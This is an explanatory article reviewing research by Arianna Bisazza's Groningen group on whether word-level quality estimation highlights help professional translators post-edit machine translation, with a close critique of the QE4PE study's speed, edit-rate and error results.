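# Arianna Bisazza on word-level quality estimation for human post-editing

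## What is word-level quality estimation, and why did Bisazza's group test it on translators?

Arianna Bisazza is an associate professor at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands who works on machine translation and what happens inside the neural networks behind it. Leiden University's *Arianna Bisazza*, a profile from an earlier post, describes her main goal as improving machine translation for challenging language pairs. In 2025 she and several colleagues, with her doctoral student Gabriele Sarti as first author, published two papers on whether software can identify the words a machine translation probably got wrong, and whether that helps the professionals who correct it.

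Translators call this correction work post-editing. They edit a machine translation by hand until it meets a required standard. This usually saves time, but if the machine translation is poor, translating from scratch may be more efficient. Liu, Dai and Li (2025) point out in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* that translators spend time and effort working out whether a draft is worth editing.

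Quality estimation (QE) is meant to take over some of that judgement. A QE system predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human reference translation. Sentence-level QE gives each sentence one score, which translation software can use to decide whether to show or discard the draft. Word-level QE marks the individual words that are probably wrong. Imminent's *Can Word-level Quality Estimation Inform and Improve Machine Translation Post-editing?*, the group's account of its project for the research centre of a translation company, gives the example of a firm's "new products line", on sale "from start of next month". A word-level system might mark "products" and "from start of", and the editor would check those places. The marks appear on screen as highlights, with different colours for minor and major errors.

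Highlights can also do harm. Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) write in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* that translators may overlook an error because it isn't highlighted, or lose time looking for a fault in a highlighted word that is correct.

### How people mark errors

Any error detector needs human labels, either for training or for evaluation. The simplest labels come from post-edits, where every word the editor changed counts as an error. Researchers can also pay annotators to mark errors directly, and two procedures for this recur in Bisazza's work.

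In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained professionals mark each faulty stretch of text, assign it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and grade its severity. A common formula subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. The formula doesn't adjust for length, so a passage with two major errors scores −10 and the same passage printed twice scores −20.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper procedure, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators mark error spans as minor or major without categorizing them, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. Translators or bilingual speakers can do it without MQM training. Kocmi and colleagues tested it on English–German output from 12 systems plus a human translation. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each agreed with an existing high-quality MQM ranking on 94.9% of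 system pairs.

The error counts behind those rankings agreed much less. Annotators found 0.53 errors per segment in the new round of MQM, compared with 3.37 in the existing one, and 0.45 and 1.00 in two rounds of ESA. Kocmi and colleagues attributed the MQM gap mainly to the different groups of annotators. So how many errors a translation is judged to have depends a good deal on who annotates it. Researchers call such differences between competent annotators human label variation, and it limits how well any detector can score against one person's marks.

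### Two detectors

Both of the 2025 papers use XCOMET, a supervised method trained on errors marked by people. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, built it on a large multilingual language model that processes text rather than generating it; the bigger version has 10.7 billion parameters. XCOMET takes the source sentence and its translation as input. For every token, which is a word or a piece of one, it computes probabilities for four labels: OK, minor, major and critical. It then joins neighbouring error tokens into one span and gives the span its most severe label.

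Guerreiro and colleagues trained their model first on about a million translations that people had given an overall score, across 36 language pairs, and then on 176,000 samples with MQM-style annotation in 14 pairs. Critical errors are rare in such data, so they created some, for instance by replacing a translation with a random sentence. This training depends on human annotation, which is expensive and unavailable for many languages.

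Monte Carlo dropout variance needs no marked errors. It is an unsupervised method that takes its signal from the translation model itself, beginning with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word:

surprisal = −log *p*(word | source and preceding words)

With natural logarithms, a word with probability 0.90 has a surprisal of about 0.1, while a word with probability 0.12 has a surprisal of about 2.1.

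High surprisal on its own is an ambiguous warning. The word may be wrong, or there may simply be several good ways to continue the sentence, which split the probability between them. Dropout gives a way to tell these apart, at least roughly. It means switching off random units in the network, something engineers normally do only during training. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, leave it on afterwards and compute each word's surprisal ten times, with different units off each time. They then take the variance, the average squared distance of the ten values from their mean:

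variance = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ₖ − *s̄*)², with *n* = 10

If a word's surprisal swings from run to run, the prediction hangs on which units happen to be working. Sarti and colleagues treat that as a measure of what the model does not know, as opposed to ambiguity in the text. Here is an invented example, with four runs to keep it short:

| Word | Surprisal in four runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
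| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.2, 1.4, 0.3, 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| C | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

For word B, the distances from the mean are −0.8, 0.4, −0.7 and 1.1. Their squares are 0.64, 0.16, 0.49 and 1.21, which average 0.625. With a cut-off of, say, 0.1, the detector marks B but not A or C, even though C is on average just as surprising as B.

The method requires access to the inside of the translation model, which customers of a commercial service usually do not have. It also works only on models that have dropout layers, and the repeated runs take a lot of computing.

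### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually judge a detector by how well its marks match human ones. Precision is the share of marked words that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the detector marks. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains two errors, and the detector ranks them first and fourth when it orders the words from most to least suspicious. If it marks the top three words, it catches one error, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. If it marks the top four, it catches both, so precision rises to 1/2 and recall to 1. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.40 with three marks and 0.67 with four.

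Because so much depends on the cut-off, the Groningen papers also use average precision (AP), which covers all cut-offs at once. AP is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a real error appears. In the example, precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so AP is 0.75. A detector that ranked words at random would score about the share of words that are errors, here 0.2. An AP of 0.3 is therefore respectable on a text with few errors, but no better than chance on a text where a third of the words are wrong.

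### From accuracy to usefulness

None of these numbers involves anybody editing a translation. Evaluation campaigns regularly measure how accurate word-level detectors are, but researchers seldom test them on human editors. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *QE4PE* that the field is therefore assuming, without saying so, that highlights will become helpful once they are accurate enough, and they set out to test that assumption.

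The assumption had some basis. Shenoy and colleagues had even tried to find the point at which highlights begin to help. They recruited 16 professional translators and one translation student to post-edit German translations of 32 segments of English Wikipedia text. Every segment had highlights from one of four sources. One was a real detector with an F1 of 63.5%, about the best available then. Shenoy and colleagues simulated the other three, with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%, by flipping some of the correct labels, more often for the parts of speech that a real detector tended to get wrong.

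Participants rated whether the highlights had helped on a scale from 1 to 9. The mean ratings were 1.5, 3.25, 7 and 8, from the least accurate highlights to the most accurate. Participants also edited faster as accuracy rose, though the difference between 85% and 95% was not significant. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that word-level QE needs an F1 of at least 80% to support post-editing, and that detectors at the time had not reached that level.

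The 80% threshold is uncertain because it lies between two accuracy levels that were tested, and was not tested itself. More seriously, no participant worked without highlights, so the experiment compares good highlights with bad ones and cannot show whether either kind is better than plain text. Shenoy and colleagues admit this. Sarti and colleagues cite the study as finding accuracy too low for "tangible productivity benefits", which is slightly more than its design can support. The quality result has a similar weakness. Final translations came closer to a reference as the highlights improved, but the simulated highlights were derived from ground-truth labels, so they steered editors towards that same reference. Shenoy and colleagues also report the same *t* value, 1.746, for all eight tests on the ratings. This is the textbook cut-off for a one-sided test with 17 participants, so they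 may have printed the threshold instead of the results.

At the two higher accuracy levels, participants preferred highlights shaded from red to green by the detector's confidence over plain red and green. But in the simulated conditions the exact shade was random, so it added no information. This is a reason not to take an editor's approval of a highlight as proof that the highlight is informative.

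Bisazza's group had meanwhile found a similar gap between measured quality and usefulness in *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022). Eighteen professional translators, three for each of six languages, worked through the same English documents, sometimes translating from scratch and sometimes post-editing drafts from Google Translate or mBART-50, an open multilingual model. The table shows each system's score on COMET, a widely used automatic metric from the same family as XCOMET, and the median gain in speed over translating from scratch.

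| Target language | Google: COMET | Google: speed gain | mBART-50: COMET | mBART-50: speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.737 | +84% | 0.452 | +10% |
| Dutch | 0.667 | +119% | 0.532 | +61% |
| Italian | 0.781 | +96% | 0.648 | +95% |
| Turkish | 1.00 | +34% | 0.755 | +12% |
| Ukrainian | 0.758 | +71% | 0.587 | +14% |
| Vietnamese | 0.724 | +32% | 0.608 | +23% |

Post-editing was faster in every language, but COMET scores were a poor predictor of how much time it saved. With Google Translate, Dutch had the lowest score and the largest gain, while Turkish had the highest score and nearly the smallest gain. The metric was more reliable within each language. In all six, Google Translate scored higher than mBART-50 and translators worked faster with it. The mismatch was therefore between languages, which such metrics are known to compare poorly. With three translators per language, differences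 between individuals may also explain some of it. The translators' own impressions were unreliable too, since four of the 18 felt that post-editing had slowed them down when it had sped up all of them.

DivEMT gave the group a method, logging professionals' work down to keystrokes and pauses, though it did not include highlights. It also fitted the aims of InDeep, a Dutch consortium with 2 million euros of public funding for research on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Bisazza is one of its principal investigators. In *InDeep × NMT*, a statement of aims for the translation part of the project, Sarti and Bisazza (2022) observed that most interpretability research on translation models pursues theoretical insight and seldom starts from the people who use the models. They wanted to move translators "from a passive proofreading routine to an active role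 in the translation process", and promised a field study with professionals to test whether their tools made post-editing more efficient and more enjoyable.

In May 2025, Bisazza (2025) announced the paper on unsupervised detectors as a further step in "our quest to bring interpretability techniques to the service of MT end users". Monte Carlo dropout variance fits that description well, since it shows editors a signal that a translation system normally discards. It is less clear whether highlighting words makes the editor's role more active, because the editor still gets a finished draft to correct.

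When the group consulted professional translators before the project's field study, the promising ideas that came up were quality scores for whole sentences and control over style and terminology, rather than word-level highlights, according to Sarti and Bisazza. Highlights were less explored, and with a 2023 grant from Imminent the group tested them with professional translators working from English into Italian and Dutch.

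## Did highlights make translators faster or change what they edited?

QE4PE includes a group of editors who worked without highlights, which Shenoy and colleagues' experiment lacked. Sarti and colleagues ran it with 42 professional translators, 21 working from English into Italian and 21 into Dutch. In each language, three edited the texts beforehand to supply the oracle highlights, twelve did the editing that the study measures, and six annotated the quality of the results. All were freelancers and native speakers of the language they translated into. Almost all had more than two years of professional experience and regularly post-edited machine translations.

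### Texts and procedure

The team chose two kinds of text that are hard for machine translation: social media posts, which contain slang and abbreviations, and biomedical abstracts, which contain technical terms. They translated the texts with NLLB 3.3B, an open model from Meta that covers 200 languages. The model had to be open because the unsupervised detector needs access to its internals.

The team ran XCOMET over 3,672 candidate documents and kept those that, in both languages, had 4 to 10 segments, an average XCOMET score between 0.3 and 0.95, and 3 to 20 suspected errors covering no more than 30% of the words. From the remaining 351, they picked 64 by hand, totaling 413 segments and 8,744 English words.

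Using XCOMET to select documents is a problem because it was also one of the detectors under test. The study excluded any document in which XCOMET flagged fewer than three errors, even if a person would have found ten. Every document therefore had highlights in the supervised condition, but not necessarily in the unsupervised one. The filter also makes the texts unlike ordinary work, where many documents would presumably have few highlights or none.

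Before the main task, all 24 core editors worked on a small set of similar documents with XCOMET's highlights. The team ranked the editors by speed, formed faster, average and slower groups of four in each language, and randomly assigned one member of each group to each highlight condition. This kept any one condition from getting all the fast editors. But each condition had only three editors per language, and most of the doubts about the results stem from this small number.

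In the main task, everyone edited the same 51 documents. The team did not tell editors where their highlights came from. Afterwards all 24 edited eight more documents without highlights, which gave a baseline for each person.

The editors worked in GroTE, a web page built for the study, with source and translation in two columns. A highlight disappears once the editor changes the word, and a button clears all the highlights in a segment. GroTE logs every keystroke and the times when an editor enters or leaves a segment. It has no translation memory, glossary or spellchecker, so that editors who knew such tools better would have no advantage. Most editors noticed that these tools were missing, but most also found the page easy to use.

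### Four highlight conditions

In the no-highlight condition, editors saw plain text. The oracle condition highlighted words as minor if two of the three people who had edited the texts beforehand had changed them, and as major if all three had. The supervised condition used the larger version of XCOMET, with its critical errors merged into the major ones. The unsupervised condition used Monte Carlo dropout variance.

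The team chose dropout variance after comparing it with plain surprisal. The table shows each method's AP in finding the oracle highlights. The last row is the average score of a single oracle editor against the consensus of all three.

| Method | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Dropout variance | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| XCOMET | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| One oracle editor | 0.53 | 0.55 |

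Dropout variance beat surprisal by a wide margin. It also beat XCOMET on documents that XCOMET had helped to select, and again on the edits from DivEMT, with scores of 0.41 and 0.42 against 0.34 and 0.35. For comparison, the oracle editors in the last row each scored only a little over 0.5 against the consensus they had helped to define.

The team then set the cut-offs for dropout variance so that it marked the same share of words as XCOMET. The match was looser when measured in characters, with unsupervised highlights covering 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, against 12% for supervised highlights in both languages. So the two groups differed in how much highlighted text they saw as well as in where the highlights were.

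### Speed

Sarti and colleagues measured speed in source characters per minute, leaving out pauses of more than five minutes. No condition was consistently faster than the others. Editors who were fast or slow in the pretask stayed that way whichever highlights they had, as Imminent had already reported in its preliminary account. The one apparent exception was that Dutch editors passed 300 characters a minute almost only without highlights or with oracle highlights, which the team takes as a sign that poorer highlights slow people down. But each condition had only one fast Dutch editor, so this compares four people.

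The team also fitted a statistical model to the time editors spent on each segment. The model explained 93% of the variance when it included the identities of the editor and the segment, and 41% without them. Differences between editors clearly matter a great deal, but the drop doesn't isolate their effect because it also reflects differences in how hard the segments were to edit. Among the factors the team measured, longer segments and a larger share of highlighted text increased editing time the most.

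The effect of highlights on speed also depended on the kind of text. The team compared each editor's speed in the main task with their speed in later work without highlights. Among editors who had highlights in the main task, two thirds were up to twice as slow with them on biomedical text, and two thirds were up to three times as fast with them on social media posts.

These figures are striking, but the baseline is small. The biomedical part of the later task consisted of two abstracts totalling 257 words, and if those were easy, everyone would seem to have been slower with highlights. Practice is a less likely explanation, since editors did not get much faster during the main task. The obvious check is to look at the six editors who had no highlights at either stage, because highlights can't explain any change in their speed. The team plots their speeds but doesn't quantify the change.

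The effect in the statistical model is in the same direction but much smaller. Assuming the logarithmic scale that such models normally use, its coefficients mean that editing with highlights took 17% to 29% less time on social media posts than the biomedical results alone would predict. The team suggests that a highlighted term in a medical abstract leads editors to check terminology, while they can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a Reddit comment. This explanation is plausible but untested.

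The paper contradicts itself about whether highlights made the Italian editors faster. According to the text, highlights had a significant impact on "increasing the editing speed" of the Italians and little effect on the Dutch. But the model predicts editing time, so the positive coefficients in the appendix (0.91 for oracle highlights, 1.18 for supervised and 0.48 for unsupervised) mean slower work.

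These three numbers compare the Italians' response to highlights with the Dutch response. The Dutch coefficients are −0.79, 0.02 and −0.07. Adding them to these numbers gives Italian effects of 0.12, 1.20 and 0.41 on biomedical text, all towards longer times. On social media posts the sums are −0.07, 0.86 and 0.19, so only oracle highlights come out as faster, and only slightly. A separate term for the highlighted share of the text adds time in every condition.

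Nothing published since has resolved this conflict. The preprint by Sarti and colleagues has the same sentence and coefficients, so the journal's typesetting didn't cause it. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026), a short summary of the doctoral dissertation that includes QE4PE, reports no meaningful differences between sources of highlights on coarse measures. It mentions "higher cognitive effort" as a drawback but doesn't discuss the conflict. In the abstract of the dissertation, which has the same title, Sarti (2025) describes highlighting as "helping translators work more efficiently while maintaining quality". The speed results in QE4PE don't support such a general claim.

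Anyone can rerun the model using the editing logs and notebook that Sarti and colleagues have released. For now, the coefficients are easier to believe than the sentence, because Italian editors with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, and more editing normally takes longer.

### How much editors changed

The table gives the share of characters that editors changed in the main task.

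| Condition | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| No highlight | 5% | 14% |
| Oracle | 12% | 10% |
| Unsupervised | 13% | 11% |
| Supervised | 16% | 9% |

Sarti and colleagues say in one passage that Dutch editors with highlights edited "33% less", and in another that they edited at roughly the same rate as those without highlights. The rounded figures give a reduction of between 21% and 36%, depending on the condition. The more cautious description is better supported by the team's statistical model of edit rates, which shows no significant change for the Dutch editors but a significant increase for the Italians with every kind of highlight.

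With highlights, the two languages are not far apart. The big gap is between the editors who had none, 5% against 14%, and each of those figures is an average over three people. A breakdown by speed shows what each of the six did:

| Editor without highlights | Italian, biomedical | Italian, social media | Dutch, biomedical | Dutch, social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 1% | 7% | 2% | 7% |
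| Average | 5% | 14% | 19% | 32% |
| Slower | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

One Dutch editor changed almost a third of the social media text. Without that person, the Dutch baseline drops to about 9%, and highlights no longer appear to reduce editing. In the questionnaire before the study, the same editor said machine translation was often wrong and led to worse quality, so the heavy editing may reflect a low opinion of the drafts.

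The Italian increase is better supported. The editor without highlights changed less than the group average in every speed group and on both kinds of text. Still, these three editors may, by chance, have been people who edit lightly.

Editors mostly changed the same parts of the text whichever highlights they saw, if any. Highlights from different sources overlapped by only 15% to 39%, but editors in different conditions agreed on 73% of edited characters. One Reddit comment asks why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, which NLLB translated into Italian as making one extra jump. In the four edited versions the team prints, one per condition, every editor replaced the jump, two with an extra step, one with extra steps, and one with an Italian idiom about somersaults. NLLB's draft also included an obligation to do this, which isn't in the English. The three editors who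 saw highlights removed the obligation, and the one who saw none left it in.

### Finding problems or prompting edits

An editor may change a highlighted word because it is wrong or only because it is highlighted. To tell these apart, the team projected the highlights onto the edits of the three people in each language who never saw any. If those people also changed the highlighted text more often than the rest, the highlights were marking likely errors.

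The measure is a ratio:

ratio = share of highlighted characters edited / share of unhighlighted characters edited

Italian editors who saw oracle highlights changed 37% of the highlighted characters and 8% of the others, so an edit was 4.62 times as likely inside a highlight as outside. Editors who saw no highlights changed 18% of those same characters and 3% of the others, a ratio of 6.00. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the share of characters edited inside and outside highlights.

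| Highlights | Editors who saw them | Ratio | Editors who did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, oracle | 37% / 8% | 4.62 | 18% / 3% | 6.00 |
| Italian, unsupervised | 25% / 11% | 2.27 | 11% / 4% | 2.75 |
| Italian, supervised | 28% / 14% | 2.00 | 14% / 4% | 3.50 |
| Dutch, oracle | 26% / 6% | 4.33 | 28% / 11% | 2.55 |
| Dutch, unsupervised | 20% / 8% | 2.50 | 22% / 12% | 1.83 |
| Dutch, supervised | 24% / 7% | 3.43 | 28% / 12% | 2.33 |

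The team's randomly placed highlights scored 1.20 for Italian and 1.14 for Dutch. Every real set did better, including those from the automatic detectors, so they all pointed to places that professionals tend to change unprompted. Even the oracle highlights covered only 45% of the changes made by the Italian editors who saw them, and 53% of those made by the Dutch editors. The team found no significant difference in precision or recall between supervised and unsupervised highlights.

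In Italian, the ratios are higher among people who never saw the highlights, which is evidence against the idea that highlighting merely drew edits to the highlighted text. The size of the rise is uncertain because the team seems to have computed the ratios from rounded percentages. For example, when 18% is divided by 3%, the true ratio could be anything from 5.0 to 7.4. For oracle highlights, the ratio rises from 3.2 to 5.7 on social media posts but falls from 5.2 to 4.0 on biomedical abstracts.

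The Italian translators who saw highlights changed about twice as much of the highlighted text as those who didn't, and roughly three times as much of the rest. A highlight is unlikely to directly prompt an edit to a word it doesn't cover. Perhaps the colours made editors suspicious of the whole translation, or perhaps the three without highlights tended to edit lightly anyway.

The Dutch ratios fall for every source of highlights and both kinds of text, so here the highlights do seem to have concentrated edits on the highlighted text. The percentages suggest that this happened because editors who saw highlights changed less of the other text. With oracle highlights, they changed 26% of the highlighted characters and 6% of the rest. Editors who saw no highlights changed 28% and 11% of the same characters. Those who saw highlights may have assumed that unhighlighted text was safe to leave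 alone.

Even this depends partly on the one heavy editor, who changed 29% of the unhighlighted characters in the social media posts. Among the slower Dutch editors, the ratio rises instead, from 2.6 to 3.2 on biomedical abstracts and from 2.5 to 2.8 on posts.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain why the Italians edited more with highlights while the Dutch shifted their edits towards the highlighted text. They argue that the set-up was identical, that the translations and detectors were about equally good in both languages, and that the difference was consistent across all subjects. They also cite research by Ge and colleagues on how culture shapes what people want from AI. But the study did not measure culture, and the breakdown by speed looks less consistent than they say. Two translation companies recruited the translators, and if each handled one language, differences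 in house practice would look the same as national ones. The team also lists each translator's propensity to edit and prior opinion of machine translation among the study's limitations. With three people per group, these individual differences are enough to produce the pattern.

The later task without highlights could help show whether the highlights caused the extra editing. If the Italian translators who had worked with highlights still changed 12% to 16% of the text without them, they were heavier editors all along. If they changed only around 5%, the highlights made the difference. The team used that task to compare speeds but reports no such comparison for edits.

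## Did highlights improve the translations, and did translators find them useful?

To find out whether the extra editing improved the translations, Sarti and colleagues randomly sampled 148 segments from the main task. Six new translators per language assessed 13 versions of each segment: the raw machine translation and the twelve edited versions. They marked errors as in MQM, proposed corrections, and then gave the segment an ESA score.

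### Quality scores

Editing raised the scores a great deal in every condition. The team grouped segments by the score of the raw translation, and in most groups the median gain was close to the largest possible, whichever highlights the editors had seen. Editors without highlights seemed to do slightly worse on social media posts, but the conditions otherwise differed little. Fast editors improved the text about as much as slow ones, so their speed didn't come from skipping errors.

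The team also used XCOMET, the supervised detector, to score the translations automatically. Its scores underestimated how much the professionals improved both kinds of text and showed almost no improvement in the biomedical abstracts, even where the raw translation was poor. The team notes that metrics of this kind are known to do badly on unfamiliar types of text.

The human scores also have problems. Sarti and colleagues state in the project's repository that there is only one set of annotations, so one strict or lenient annotator can decide how a version scores. In one Dutch segment, an annotator found no errors in the raw translation and gave it 100. An editor with oracle highlights then changed only the last word, *onderwijs* (education), which all three oracle editors had also changed. A different annotator gave the edited version 80 because of a supposed mistranslation that the first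 annotator had accepted in the raw text. The second annotator's corrected version also restored *onderwijs*.

This kind of noise probably inflates the gains. Some raw translations score low only because their annotator was strict, and they will tend to score higher when scored again, whatever the editor does. But every condition started from the same raw scores, so the noise should affect comparisons between conditions less.

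### Remaining errors

The MQM annotations show larger differences. The table gives the number of errors left in the 148 segments, averaged over the three editors in each condition. The penalty columns combine major and minor errors using the common MQM formula.

| Version | Italian: major | Italian: minor | Italian: penalty | Dutch: major | Dutch: minor | Dutch: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
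| Raw translation | 55 | 95 | 370 | 39 | 95 | 290 |
| No highlight | 19 | 79 | 174 | 24 | 77 | 197 |
| Oracle | 6 | 38 | 68 | 32 | 88 | 248 |
| Unsupervised | 42 | 77 | 287 | 18 | 66 | 156 |
| Supervised | 28 | 71 | 211 | 30 | 104 | 254 |

The paper is inconsistent about which numbers count major errors. A caption gives the order as minor then major, but the detailed breakdown by category lists major first. The table above follows the breakdown, because under the caption's order 13 of the 14 punctuation errors in the raw Italian translation would be major. If the caption were right, Italian editors with automatic highlights would have left slightly fewer major errors than those without, instead of many more.

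On the more plausible reading, automatic highlights sometimes left the text worse than no highlights did. Italian editors with unsupervised highlights left more than twice as many major errors as those without highlights, although they changed more than twice as much of the text. In Dutch, the text edited with supervised highlights had 134 errors, as many as the unedited translation, though fewer were major. Oracle highlights gave the best results in Italian and unsupervised highlights the best in Dutch, with no highlights second in both languages.

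Sarti and colleagues see a clear relation between these error counts and how well each set of highlights predicted the edits of people who never saw the highlights. The relation holds for Italian, where oracle highlights predicted edits best and left the fewest errors, followed by supervised and then unsupervised highlights. In Dutch, however, unsupervised highlights predicted edits worst but left the fewest errors.

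The team gives no significance test for the error counts, and some details suggest that the counts depended heavily on the annotators. The Italian texts edited with unsupervised highlights contained 24 major mistranslations on average, compared with 21 in the raw translation. Either these editors introduced new mistranslations while fixing old ones, or their annotators were stricter. In the Dutch supervised condition, most of the excess over plain text comes from readability errors, with 47 against 21. Readability is largely a matter of taste, so annotators can easily disagree about it. The oracle result in Italian is the hardest to dismiss, because the gap is large and appears in accuracy, style and grammar.

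### Planted errors

Annotators' judgments depend less on taste when an error is blatant. Before producing the highlights, the team inserted 13 critical errors into the translations, the same ones in both languages. They swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms, reversed the meaning of a verb, and replaced the name of one enzyme with another. They then checked every edited version by hand.

Each condition had six editors and 13 errors, which gave 78 chances to fix an error. Editors without highlights fixed the error in 44% of these, and those with highlights did so in 60% to 63%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the team reports for each error.

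| Condition | Errors marked | Fixed, all 13 errors | Fixed, leaving out one abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlight | – | 34 of 78 (44%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
| Oracle | 65% | 49 of 78 (63%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Unsupervised | 100% | 47 of 78 (60%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Supervised | 62% | 47 of 78 (60%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

This is the best evidence in the study that highlights help, but a good part of it comes from a single document. Three of the errors were wrong acronyms in one biomedical abstract. None of the editors without highlights fixed any of them, while those with highlights fixed between 5 and 9 out of 18. Without that abstract (last column), the advantage shrinks from 16–19 percentage points to 8–13. Highlights may well be most useful for acronyms, since a wrong letter is easy to miss, but three errors in one text are too few to establish that.

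The baseline is also shaky because half of the editors without highlights were the three Italians who changed only 5% of the text, a problem that affects the whole study. People who edit that lightly would probably miss more planted errors with or without highlights, and the team doesn't break the results down by language.

The unsupervised method marked every planted error and the supervised method marked only 62%, but both groups of editors fixed 47%, so perfect detection brought no visible advantage. This may be partly because the unsupervised highlights covered more of the text, which makes each one easier to ignore. The perfect score also probably overstates how well the method detects real errors. It relies on the translation model's own uncertainty, and the model did not choose the planted words, whereas it did choose the words in real errors, sometimes with confidence.

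Highlights may also work partly as a general warning. If colours on the screen make editors check everything more carefully, their exact position matters less. This fits what happened with one wrong acronym, which the supervised method did not highlight in either language. Two of the six editors in that condition fixed it, compared with one of six who had no highlights.

An added phrase had the opposite result. The supervised method missed it in both languages too, and only three of the six editors who had that method's highlights removed it, compared with all six editors without highlights. The editors seem to have relied on the highlights and assumed that unmarked text was correct. The results are consistent with this for errors that the supervised method marked in both languages, where its editors fixed 28 of 36, against 22 of 36 for editors without highlights. These differences amount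 to only a few editors, though, and there is little evidence for either explanation.

Editors may miss an error even when the highlight is in the right place. The team reversed the meaning of a sentence reporting that a study had found no significant differences in patients' main diagnoses by removing the negation from its translations. Both automatic methods marked the error in both languages. Half of the editors with supervised highlights fixed it, the same share as without highlights, and only a third of those with unsupervised highlights did. A missing word can't be highlighted, so the highlight has to go on the words around it, and editors see nothing wrong with those until they check the English.

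In the 2026 summary of his dissertation, Sarti describes these results as a "15-20% reduction in critical errors". The figures are actually percentage-point increases in the share of errors that editors fixed. The share left unfixed fell from 56% to between 37% and 40%, a relative reduction of about a third. Taken literally, the summary understates the effect, and it doesn't indicate how few editors and errors the result is based on. The claim in Sarti's dissertation abstract that highlights maintain quality fits the ESA scores, but it's harder to reconcile with the MQM counts for Italian editors who had automatic highlights.

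### What the editors thought

Most editors didn't believe the highlights had helped them. After the main task, Sarti and colleagues asked the 18 who had worked with highlights to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only two agreed, with a 4 or 5, that highlights had made them faster, and only one agreed that they had improved quality. Three agreed that highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. All three were from the slower Italian group, one in each highlight condition.

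The source of the highlights made little difference to these opinions. On average, editors rated the accuracy of oracle and unsupervised highlights 2.8 out of 5, and that of supervised highlights 2.3. For usefulness, unsupervised highlights averaged 2.7, and oracle and supervised highlights 2.0. With six people per group, the ranking means little, but there is no sign that editors recognized the oracle highlights as better.

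The translators' comments were mostly negative. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others noticed that the highlights had missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and checked each sentence themselves. But one editor with oracle highlights found the work faster and easier.

Sarti's summary mentions higher cognitive effort, but the questionnaire supports this only modestly, as four of the 18 agreed that highlights increased their effort.

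These opinions are compatible with the result on critical errors. Editors without highlights fixed 5.7 of the 13 planted errors on average, and those with highlights fixed about 8. An editor is unlikely to notice about two extra corrections spread over 51 documents, and can't know what they would have missed without the highlights. But they do notice every highlight on a word that seems fine. The opinions still matter, because editors who find the highlights annoying will probably turn them off and lose any benefit.

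### Is accuracy the bottleneck?

Sarti and colleagues conclude that more accurate detectors may not be enough to make highlights useful. Their main reason is that oracle highlights, the best case in the study, brought limited gains over automatic ones, and editors were no more satisfied with them. By contrast, participants in the German experiment by Shenoy and colleagues liked highlights much better as accuracy rose.

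The argument depends on editors finding the oracle highlights accurate, and it's doubtful that they did. The editors who saw them left well over half of the highlighted characters unchanged. The F1 between oracle highlights and these editors' own changes was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the language and the kind of text. Counting by character exaggerates the mismatch, because an Italian editor who changes *traduttore* (a male translator) to *traduttrice* (a female one) changes only the ending, even if the highlight on the whole word was right. Still, many of the highlights must have looked like false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues simulated their best highlights, so their accuracy figures measure something different.

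The study therefore shows that highlights based on a consensus of three professionals don't satisfy a fourth. It doesn't show what would happen if highlights matched what a particular editor wanted to change. Such highlights may be impossible to build. If so, the team's practical conclusion would still hold, but the reason would be that competent translators disagree, which a better detector can't change.

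The team acknowledges that its choices may have affected the results, including the cut-offs for unsupervised highlights and the majority vote behind the oracle ones. It also expects highlights to help little in other settings. In languages with less training data, both translation models and error detectors are likely to be worse. Because highlights helped so little with difficult texts, the team thinks they will probably help even less with easier ones, such as news or Wikipedia text in major languages. That seems reasonable for average quality but less obvious for critical errors, which may be easier to overlook in a translation that is otherwise good.

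The team suggests that future studies test highlights with language learners and other non-professionals, and combine them with suggested edits that would show why a word is marked. It also wants new tools to reduce mental effort rather than only raise productivity.

### Suggested corrections

A group centred on Leiden University has since tried the second idea. For *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) recruited eight professional translators working from English into Dutch. Each edited eight texts of about 200 words, two in each of four conditions, so every translator served as their own baseline. This design removes the biggest weakness of QE4PE, though the sample is still small.

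Half of the texts were biomedical texts from the QE4PE collection, and half were news. xTower, a large language model trained for translation tasks, produced the drafts. Translators saw no highlights in one condition and highlights from XCOMET in another. For the other two conditions, xTower also wrote a corrected version of each draft, and the researchers highlighted where it differed from the original. One of these conditions showed only the highlights. In the other, translators could also point at a highlight to see the correction and click to insert it.

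None of this made the translators faster (*p* = 0.53) or changed overall quality (*p* = 0.65), as judged by one experienced translator. The results for planted errors were very different. Each text contained two critical errors, which gave 32 chances per condition. Translators fixed 62.5% in plain text and 90.6% with either kind of highlight. With suggested corrections they fixed 84.4%, a difference of only two errors from the highlights alone. (The raw counts printed beside these percentages don't all match them.)

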